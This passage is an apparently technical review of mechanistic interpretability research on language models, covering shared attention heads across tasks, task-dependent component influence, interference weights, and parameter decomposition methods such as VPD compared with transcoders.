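Lists of heads can also make tasks look more separate than they are. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce words that appeared earlier in the prompt, even when they are wrong. For instance, a sentence stating that Tokyo is the capital of Japan may raise the probability the model gives to Tokyo as the capital of China. Niu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the heads responsible are largely specific to the relation, such as the one between country and capital.

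Zheng and Shi used 19 relations in four families and worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. For each relation, they trained a mask to find heads whose removal makes the model favour the right answer over the distracting one, and kept the top 80 of 1,024. They also made a "global" list by searching on a mixture of all the relations.

The lists differed by relation, but they shared an average of 32.84 heads with the global list, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi add that 75 of the 80 global heads appeared in at least one relation's list, but about 63 would do so even if each of the 19 lists were 80 heads chosen at random.

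The ablations are more convincing. Recovery is the amount an ablation increases the right answer's lead over the distractor, divided by the amount the distractor had reduced that lead. A recovery of 1 means the ablation exactly cancels the distractor's effect.

| Heads removed (80 in each case) | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Global list | 1.46 |
| List for the relation itself | 1.40 |
| List for the relation's family | 1.31 |
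| Family list with all global heads excluded | 0.96 |
| Heads that the relations' lists rarely include | 0.08 |

The global list worked as well as the lists tailored to each relation, and removing it did less harm to completions without a distractor. A tailored list still worked best on its own relation, and somewhat better within its family than outside it. Zheng and Shi conclude that each list combines a common part with parts specific to the family and the relation. They replicated the main experiments on two other models.

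The fourth row of the table, however, shows that the family lists still cancelled almost all of the distractor's effect without any of the global heads. The model therefore contains more than one set of heads whose removal works, and two searches could return different sets by chance. This makes different lists of heads weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Finding similar lists of MLP blocks is also weak evidence that a mechanism is shared.

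All 19 relations involve the same kind of mistake, so a common mechanism is plausible from the start. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied tasks that are less alike. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and looked for heads through which the number of each symbol affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Ablating a set of heads had to remove the effect of the counts, and patching in the heads' mean outputs from the opposite condition had to reproduce it. The second test was needed because ablation might remove the effect simply by disrupting the model.

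They then tested eight of these heads on a task in which the model read sixteen written reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and judged which state more reports supported. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for ablating random heads from the same layers. The heads matter in both settings, but both require a yes or no answer, so the heads might help weigh evidence or might only help choose between "yes" and "no".

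### A shared algorithm or shared infrastructure

Overlap may be evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues present the strongest evidence for this, because they compared individual heads, described what the heads do, and found that changing some of them affected others as predicted. The contextual entrainment results also fit this interpretation, since lists of 80 heads out of 1,024 could have had no heads in common.

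Alternatively, tasks may share components because those components are so large, or so generally useful, that every task depends on them. This better explains most of the component-level overlap that Li and Subramani found, which extends even to unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. As with whole layers, ablating an MLP block can harm two tasks even if they use different neurons inside it.

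Comparing overlap with chance does not show which of these readings is right. The attention sink in Llama appears in all six circuits, which would almost never happen by chance, but it explains little about how the model adds numbers. A fairer baseline is the overlap with unrelated tasks in the same model, using the same method and circuits of similar size. By that standard, some overlap reflects how closely tasks are related. Under RelP, component-level circuits for different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of about 0.38, while the values among CopyColors and the two ARC tasks were between 0.46 and 0.86. All three are multiple-choice tasks, so the extra overlap may come from choosing a lettered answer rather than from working out which answer is right.

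## Whether a shared component does the same work in every task

Two tasks can depend on the same attention head even if the head responds to different information in each, or affects different later parts of the model. A list of shared heads doesn't show these differences. For example, the inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium were active in both tasks studied but helped in only one.

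### Importance and influence

A component's importance for a task is how much worse the model's answer gets when researchers remove the component or replace its output with a mean. Its influence on a later component is how much the later component's activity changes when researchers shift the earlier one's output.

These can come apart. Suppose a head outputs a signal $s$, and two later heads turn it into the answer $y$:

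$$a = c\,s, \qquad b = (1-c)\,s, \qquad y = a + b$$

The prompt sets $c$ to 1 when the task is to copy a word and to 0 when the task is to reverse it. If $s$ is 1, removing the early head lowers $y$ by 1 in both tasks, so its importance is the same. But its influence on $a$ is 1 when copying and 0 when reversing, while its influence on $b$ is 0 when copying and 1 when reversing. Averaging over the two tasks gives an influence of 0.5 on each later head, which is wrong for both tasks.

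### The same facts under two instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett measured importance and influence in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using tasks that differ only in the instruction. Each prompt lists which of three arrows (A → B, B → C and A → C) are present in a small diagram whose points have made-up names such as "Pibepaka". Under one instruction, the model has to say whether A → B and B → C are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. Under the other, it has to say whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. If the path exists but the direct arrow doesn't, the answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

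They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each one they chose three attention heads at increasing depths, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They shifted a head's output up and down by two standard deviations along the direction that separates the two instructions. If $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the resulting activities at a later site $j$, the influence of head $i$ on that site is

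$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{4}$$

The rest of the model keeps running, so this includes indirect effects through other components. To measure importance, they replaced a site's output with its mean over reference prompts and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the other answer dropped.

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled H1's influence on H3, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, but reduced its influence on the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346. Its influence on H2 went from −0.0145 to 0.0010. These changes would not show in a single number for how active or important H1 is. Influence also changed in the other four models, where the largest changes involved H2.

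Mohapatra and Bassett then tested whether influence or importance changes more between tasks in four of the models. They treated the six influences between sites as one vector and the four importances as another, and measured the angle by which each vector turned when the instruction changed. The influence vector turned further than the importance vector in every model, by between 0.83 degrees (Falcon-H1-7B) and 30.17 degrees (Gemma-2-9B).

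This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the residual-stream site dominates the importance vector. The stream carries the combined output of all earlier components, so replacing it does far more damage than replacing one head. The site accounts for 97.8% to 99.95% of the vector's squared length. Suppose the importances are (0.5, 0, 0, 8) under one instruction and (0, 0.5, 0, 8) under the other, where the last entry is the residual-stream site. A different head matters under each instruction, but the angle between the two vectors is only 5 degrees, compared with 90 degrees if the last entry is left out.

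The angle between two importance vectors also doesn't reflect differences in their overall size. In Gemma, the residual site's importance fell from 8.04 points under the path question to 3.31 under the direct-arrow question, but the importance vectors for the two questions were only about 4 degrees apart.

With the residual site left out, influence changed more between tasks than importance did in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less in Gemma and Falcon-H1-7B. None of these differences was statistically clear. The experiment is good evidence that influence depends on the task, but not that it changes more than importance does.

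### Switching the task without changing the prompt

Changing the instruction changes both the task and the text the model reads. To separate the two, Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activity inside Gemma and Qwen. They used two simpler questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They computed the mean difference in the residual stream between the two questions, using only reference prompts on which both have the same answer. They then added this difference at an early layer while the prompt still asked about Fact 1, or subtracted it when the prompt asked about Fact 2.

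Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and stayed correct on all 512 where the two answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The heads also began to respond to the other fact. A head's response to a fact here is the mean squared change in its output when that fact switches between present and absent. When the question in the prompt was about Fact 1, the edit reduced H3's response to Fact 1 in Gemma from 16.4 to 0.14 and raised its response to Fact 2 from 0.21 to 16.7.

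The change extended beyond the selected heads. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head from −1 to 1 for how far its responses moved towards the other fact, and the median score in the late layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The pattern of influence among the selected sites also moved close to the one they had measured under the other instruction. The squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

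We could describe H3 as having two roles, reading Fact 1 in one task and Fact 2 in the other, or as having one role, carrying whichever fact the question is about. The one-role description is shorter, but we can use it to predict what the head will do only if we also know the task.

H2 and H3 explain little of the change in the answer. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either head to its unedited output, they reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect. Other components must either produce most of the change or compensate when one of these heads is restored.

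### Predicting how a later head responds

If a component's influence depends on the task, a description that averages over tasks should predict the effects of interventions less accurately. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with a linear response map, a matrix that predicts how H3's output changes when H2's output changes.

They built each map from two shifts of H2, one along a direction associated with each fact. Let $\mathbf{a}_k$ be the difference in H2's output between the positive and negative shifts along direction $k$, and let $\mathbf{b}_k$ be the resulting difference in H3's output. The map is

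$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\mathbf{b}_k\,\mathbf{a}_k^\top}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_k\rVert^2}$$

Each term turns $\mathbf{a}_k$ into $\mathbf{b}_k$ and ignores any change perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}_k$. For every prompt, they made one map for the unedited model and one for the edited model. They tested the maps by replacing H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different. This changed H2's output by $\mathbf{d}$, and they compared the predicted response $M\mathbf{d}$ with H3's actual response.

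| Prediction | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No response in H3 | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Replacing the averaged map with the one for the current condition cut the error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Most of the improvement came from the two facts the questions are about.

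The small improvement in Qwen is weak evidence that averaging is harmless there. Even the map for the current condition leaves 81% of the error from predicting no response, compared with 18% in Gemma, so the Qwen map has little accuracy to lose through averaging. H3 in Qwen may respond nonlinearly, or H2's real changes may lie mostly outside the two directions used to build the map. The construction is also crude. If the two directions are perpendicular, the map predicts only half the measured response to a shift along either one.

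The gap between the models persisted in versions fine-tuned on similar tasks, where the improvements were 50.9% and 2.2%. Every map was tested on the prompt it came from, so it might not work for other prompts with the same instruction.

The input matters as well as the instruction. Mohapatra and Bassett asked the fine-tuned models whether two arrows were both present, so each arrow could affect the answer only if the other was present. When the arrow could affect the answer, the same shift in H2 produced a response in H3 that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. After they subtracted the effect of random shifts, however, the response was larger for only one of the two arrows in Gemma, and the effect for the other was slightly negative.

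### Heads that represent the task

A head can also do the same job in prompts that look different. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with lists of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They converted each head's output into the words it would make more likely and looked for words that describe the task. On capital-city prompts, some heads make "cities" more likely, rather than "Tokyo". They call these lexical task heads.

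Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. But a head counts as lexical even if one of its top ten words matches a list of task words on only 10% of the prompts, so a shared head may do nothing recognisable on most of them.

Patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same work. Yang and colleagues took the heads' mean outputs from one kind of prompt, scaled them, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had answered incorrectly. Means from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Means from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the tasks shared some of the heads.

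A head's output can stay the same across wordings of a task but change between tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 favours words for "cities" on capital-city prompts of both kinds, but words for "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. Its general role may be to represent the kind of answer required. Averaging over wordings would preserve what the head does for capital cities, but averaging over these two tasks would mix cities with companies.

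Even an average over prompts for one task can leave out why the model fails on some of them. Lexical heads had stronger outputs on prompts the model answered correctly, and strengthening those outputs fixed some of the failures. The mean output shows what the heads represent, but not which prompts activate them too weakly.

### The same attention pattern with different effects

Researchers often infer what an attention head does from where it attends. If this were reliable, they could identify previous-token heads once and expect them to play a similar role in every task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested such inferences on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters.

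Besides IOI, the tasks were to complete a year so that it falls after a given one, to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and to recall which of two cities a named person lives in. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with means. For the previous-token heads in two of the models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Pythia 1B (percentage points) | OLMoE 1B-7B (percentage points) |
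|---|---|---|
| IOI | −82 | +26 |
| Later year | 0 | −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | −28 | −58 |
| Person's city | −6 | −38 |

Within each model, these are the same heads in every row. Removing them hurts Pythia on IOI but not on choosing a later year, and it improves OLMoE's IOI score by 26 points. With the heads in place, OLMoE already ranked the correct name above the other name on 99.6% of IOI prompts, and most of its errors were words that are not names. The gain therefore probably comes from making those words less likely, and doesn't show that the heads make OLMoE rank the wrong name first.

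Heads chosen for the task itself can also lower accuracy. In Pythia, Xu selected five heads that attend to the city of the person in question. Removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token in the text, and they attend to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one. Xu also chose five heads after excluding those that attend mainly to the first token, and removing these five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo 1B, where some of the excluded heads were helping.

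Accuracy can miss a head's contribution. Removing inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy on IOI, but reduced the correct name's average lead from 3.95 points to 0.95. A large drop in accuracy also needs to be compared with the drop from removing random heads. When OLMo was continuing sequences, removing five selected heads from the first layer lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average.

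### Fixed weights between features

Learned features offer a possible way around these changing roles. If one feature writes to the residual stream along a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a later feature reads along $\mathbf{e}_j$, their direct connection has the strength

$$V_{ij} = \mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Researchers at Anthropic call this a virtual weight. It is the same for every input, so a complete table of virtual weights would describe the model's direct connections on any prompt. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work used these weights alongside attribution graphs, which show how features produced a model's output on one prompt.

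Superposition makes the raw table misleading. In the earlier example, five features lie 72 degrees apart in two dimensions. If each one writes and reads along its own direction, it has a virtual weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two, even if the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that such weights are a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single prompts to a global account. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights.

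A later Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives an example from a one-layer transformer trained on text. The strongest direct weight from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually override it.

The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness (roughly how much removing it changes the predicted probabilities) and its helpfulness (how much removing it raises the loss on average). The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But some of the largest weights were helpful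 and some of the effective ones were harmful, so neither size nor effectiveness is enough to identify interference.

Anthropic's earlier way of reducing interference was to take account of how often two features are active together. A simple measure of this kind is

$$\bar{V}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\big]$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the earlier and later features, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. If the features are never active together, the result is zero, however large the virtual weight. This removes many connections that the model never uses.

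The average also hides how a connection's effect varies across inputs. Suppose one connection has a virtual weight of 2 and its features are active together on 1% of inputs, while another has a weight of 0.1 and its features are active together on 20%. If $a_i = 1$ whenever the features are active together, both connections have $\bar{V} = 0.02$, but the first has twenty times the effect on the inputs where its features are active together.

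Looking at connections one at a time can also mislead. One feature in the tiny model is active on line breaks. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the attention heads supply an almost opposite input, and the two sum to roughly a constant. Someone who looked only at the positional weights could wrongly conclude that the feature detects where a token is. Averaging each connection over inputs would still show two strong inputs that mostly cancel.

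A table restricted to one kind of input can be much easier to read. Anthropic looked at simple addition problems and kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense as steps in addition. For example, features that detect numbers ending in 6 and 9 support an answer ending in 5. The weights are still the same for every input, but the choice of features makes the description specific to addition.

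### Whether separate effects add up

Descriptions of single features would be most useful if researchers could predict the effect of several features by adding up their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how far this works. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the effect on a score such as the correct answer's lead. They fitted the model

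$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

where $S$ is the set of features that remain and $\theta_i$ is the separate effect of feature $i$. They used 256 subsets to fit the model and 128 others to test it.

Across 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, the additive model left a median of between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variation unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the mean rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996. The additive model is therefore a good approximation here, though it usually worked less well at earlier layers. For factual completions in Mistral-7B, it left 27% of the variation unexplained at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24.

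The choice of features also affected how well the additive model fit. It did worse in all 18 combinations when Ma and colleagues described the same part of the layer's activity using random rotations of the features. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%.

However, the fitted effects differ from those measured by removing one feature at a time from an intact model. In the earlier example of two nodes that each suffice for an output of 1, removing either node alone changes nothing, so adding the two ablation effects would wrongly predict that removing both changes nothing. Yet an additive model fitted to all four combinations of kept and removed nodes gives each node an effect of 0.5 and explains two-thirds of the variation in the output. A low residual in Ma and colleagues' test therefore does not guarantee that the effects of single ablations sum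 to the effect of removing the same features together.

Summing the effects of individual features worked much less well for steering, where researchers add features to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 features, each at a different layer, to Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 39%. One likely reason the effects don't simply add up is that each later feature enters a residual stream that the earlier ones have already changed.

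### When an average over inputs is enough

An average is a fair summary of a component's effect if the effect varies little between the inputs it covers. Let $e$ be the effect in one condition, with mean $\bar{e}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across conditions. Using the mean everywhere leaves this fraction of the squared error from predicting no effect:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\bar{e}^2}$$

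If a component's effect is 1 in one task and 0.8 in another, using the average for both leaves about 1% of the squared error, so one description is enough. In the copying and reversing example, the average leaves 50%. If the effects are equal and opposite, it leaves 100% and is useless. For Pythia's previous-token heads in Xu's four tasks, the mean effect is a loss of 29 points, and using it for every task leaves more than half of the squared error. As with the covariance formula for averaged weights, the error depends on variation that the mean does not record, so researchers have to report the spread or measure each condition separately.

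An average over many inputs can be adequate for deciding which weights to prune, because the goal is to limit the average loss, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a component is safe to remove, since a rare but large effect might be the one that matters.

Researchers can divide the inputs more and more finely, until they have a separate description for each prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tracing method for this called ACC++, which focuses particularly on why each head attends where it does. Such descriptions avoid averaging over prompts, but researchers still have to work out which findings hold more widely.

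A reasonable compromise is to begin with one description per task and split it only when this improves predictions on new prompts. The results for lexical heads suggest that one description can cover several wordings of a task. However, the experiments with arrows suggest that even a single instruction may need more than one description. If the separate descriptions also predict poorly, as the response maps do in Qwen, dividing the inputs further may not help, and researchers may need to choose different parts.

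## Splitting the weights into parts that need not follow heads or layers

A network's computations may cross the fixed borders of heads, layers and clusters of neurons. Parameter decomposition tries to find parts without setting their borders in advance. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler parts and trains these parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Each part can include a share of any weight, so one part can span several attention heads, and one head can contain shares of many parts.

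### Sums of rank-one matrices

Current versions of the method split each weight matrix separately:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} \vec{u}_c\,\vec{v}_c^{\,\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a parameter subcomponent, that turns an activity vector $\vec{x}$ into $\vec{u}_c(\vec{v}_c\cdot\vec{x})$. The result always lies along $\vec{u}_c$, and its size depends only on how far $\vec{x}$ points along $\vec{v}_c$.

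The small network with $y_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $y_2 = h_2 + h_3$ has one weight matrix, which we can split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}(1,0,0)+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}(0,1,0)+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}(0,0,1)$$

The middle subcomponent takes $h_2$ and adds it to both outputs, so this description shows that the outputs share $h_2$, which a division into two modules hides. The description has three terms, although the matrix has rank two. Allowing more terms than the rank matters for layers in superposition, which have more features than dimensions.

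The same matrix can be split in other ways, for example into one subcomponent for each output, $(1,0)^\top(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1)^\top(0,1,1)$, with no shared part. The method chooses between splits by counting how many subcomponents the network needs on each input. If the units are usually active one at a time, the first split needs one subcomponent per input, while the second needs two whenever $h_2$ is active. If all three units are always active and vary independently, the first split needs three and the second only two. Whether a shared part appears therefore depends partly on the data.

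### Four aims

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They reasoned that even if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, the fact could still correspond to a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along that direction should affect the output only on inputs for which the network uses the fact.

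*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which describes the most recent version, has four aims for a decomposition:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- The needed parts are enough to produce the output, whatever combination of the other parts is ablated.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The first aim rules out a replacement network that produces the same outputs from unrelated weights. The last aim prevents the trivial answer that the whole network is a single part.

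To apply the second and third aims, researchers train an additional network that predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. They then multiply each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1, so the subcomponent stays fully in place, while an importance of 0 lets the mask take any value from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. Training penalises both high importances and differences between the outputs of the masked and original models. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only where ablating it would change the output.

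A rank-one subcomponent can still be too complex, because it can do two unrelated jobs. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when $\vec{v}_c\cdot\vec{x}$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions $s$ at which a subcomponent is important, roughly $s\log_2(1+s)$. One subcomponent that is important at 500 positions incurs a penalty of about 4,480, while two that are important at 250 each incur about 3,990 in total, so splitting up the two jobs lowers the penalty.

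### Why the other parts must be removable in any combination

A much weaker version of the third aim would require only that the output stay correct when all the unneeded parts are ablated at once. A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows why this fails. Suppose there are ten training inputs, and we invent ten parts, each with a weight of 2, and assign one to each input. We add an eleventh part with a weight of −18, which we declare unimportant everywhere. The parts add up to 10 × 2 − 18 = 2, the original weight. Each input needs only one part, and keeping that part alone gives the right output, so these invented parts pass the check.

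The decomposition is still wrong, because it describes ten mechanisms and the network has only one. Ablating other combinations of parts shows this. On the first input, keeping the first part and restoring the second gives a weight of 4, which doubles the output, even though the second part was supposed to be irrelevant to this input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate set of weights for each training input, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input. One leftover part again makes the parts add up to the model's weights. This amounts to a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it without looking inside the model, and it would not work on new inputs.

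The stricter test also covers parts whose effects cancel. If one part adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. Both parts are therefore important under the stricter test, though the weaker test could count both as unimportant. The tiny circuits that seemed faithful because the effects of ablated parts happened to cancel would fail the stricter test for the same reason.

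Another benefit is that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose the network needs the set of parts $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ on input $x_2$. If all other parts are removable in any combination, the two sets together must work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\mid\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\mid\theta)$$

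where $\theta$ is the full set of weights and $\theta_i$ is one part. In the doubling example, the union of the first two parts has a weight of 4 and is wrong on both inputs. With a sound decomposition, researchers could start with single prompts, combine them into an account of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and then combine behaviours. Parts in both $S_1$ and $S_2$ would be candidates for shared components, and the ablations would already have tested that each input needs them. Circuits that researchers find separately for each task offer no such guarantee.

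### A mechanism spread over two layers

The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output for a given input. It then kept the highest-scoring parts and trained them to reproduce the output together, but did not yet test all combinations of parts. Each part was as large as the whole network and could include weights from any layer, with a penalty on using more layers or ranks than necessary.

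This let Braun and colleagues test the method on a mechanism that spans layers. They trained a network with 100 inputs to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers, so each neuron had to take part in several of the 100 functions. The trained network also spread individual functions over both layers. A description by layer would show only that every function uses both layers, and a description by neuron would show heavy overlap but little sign that the network computes 100 separate functions.

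The decomposition started with 200 parts and mostly produced one for each function. These parts used roughly the same neurons in both layers as the original network did. But some parts covered two functions, which happened more often than in a version with a single MLP layer, and some functions needed more than one part. In the single-layer version, the researchers ablated half of the parts at random. The error usually stayed low when they spared the parts that the current input needed, and rose sharply when they ablated those parts too.

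The method was impractical for much larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey listed three problems with it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). Every part took as much memory as the entire network. Researchers had to choose in advance how many parts an input should need, and the results were sensitive to this choice. The method also relied on gradients, which often estimate causal importance badly, a weakness that also affects attribution methods for finding circuits.

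Their stochastic version introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the learned importances and the masks, with each $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy models and in two harder ones, including a deeper network with functions spread across its layers. But because each subcomponent now lay in a single matrix, researchers had to group the subcomponents that belonged to the same function. The right groups were obvious in the toy models but would not be in a network with unknown structure.

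### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. The earlier importance function used information from only one position at a time, so it would give both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same score, although the second probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith therefore let the function use information from other positions too.

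The first model was a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and no MLPs, trained on a task that requires an induction circuit. A special token appears twice in a sequence, the second time at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The decomposition found a single subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were important at the positions where a two-step induction circuit would need them. The second layer's value matrix had 11 subcomponents, about five of which were important at a time. This makes sense because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which a single direction could hardly do.

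They also decomposed GPT-2 small, but only on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP block were important only on Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for either athlete in the original model made his sport much less likely and left the other sentence largely unaffected. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

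Two sentences are too few to establish how GPT-2 stores facts, since many different decompositions could reproduce two predictions. Christensen and Smith warn that a decomposition covering little of the model can add new computations to its unused parts, and they changed the training to discourage this. The suppression experiment is less open to the objection because it changes the original model's weights.

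### A language model in about 10,000 parts

A serious weakness of random masks became clear in larger models. With thousands of subcomponents, a random draw is very unlikely to hit the worst combination, so the average error can be small even if some combinations ruin the output. In a decomposition trained without an adversary, a search for harmful masks could make the output worse than random guessing. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presented in April 2026 under the name VPD, adds such a search to training. At every step, an optimiser adjusts the $r_c$ to maximise the error, and the decomposition then learns to withstand the resulting masks. Training still includes random masks.

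The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. An average token position needed 205 subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

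This is a much shorter description of what happens at one position, but it loses some of the model's ability. The mean loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 when only subcomponents with an importance above zero remained. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation. The short description may therefore be worst at covering the behaviour that the model learned last.

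The importance network, which predicts which subcomponents are needed, is also large. It is an eight-layer transformer whose layer sizes imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain, and it takes later tokens as input. A network this powerful could produce good outputs by itself through its choice of masks, and the researchers note that training with the predicted importances as masks would give almost perfect but meaningless reconstructions. The random and adversarial masks limit this risk. Flexible translations in causal abstraction raise a similar worry, because the translation could end up doing the computation.

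### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders, the main alternative for MLP blocks, are separate networks that learn to reproduce a block's output from its input using few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to several later layers. Replacing all four MLP blocks raised the loss less with VPD than with either type of transcoder for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts.

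That comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on the activity of each layer. The researchers therefore trained two versions of the transcoders on the final output. One version received the original model's activity as input, and the other received activity that earlier transcoders had altered. The researchers tested each version with both kinds of input.

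| Replacement for the MLP blocks | Increase in loss, original activity as input | Increase in loss, altered activity as input |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activity | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered activity | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when each is tested under the condition it was trained in. Its advantage is that its error stays about the same when conditions change. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for errors present during training, so they describe what each MLP block does poorly even though they replace the blocks well in that one setting. VPD's subcomponents are less able to compensate in this way because they are parts of the original weights and use the original nonlinear functions.

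Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, which means that a transcoder allowed more features tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. The number of features therefore reflects the researchers' choice as much as the model. The doubling network with ten invented parts is an extreme case. VPD should resist splitting because the extra copies would interfere with one another under ablation. To check, the researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently from the 9,972 figure. Transcoders used nearly all their available features.

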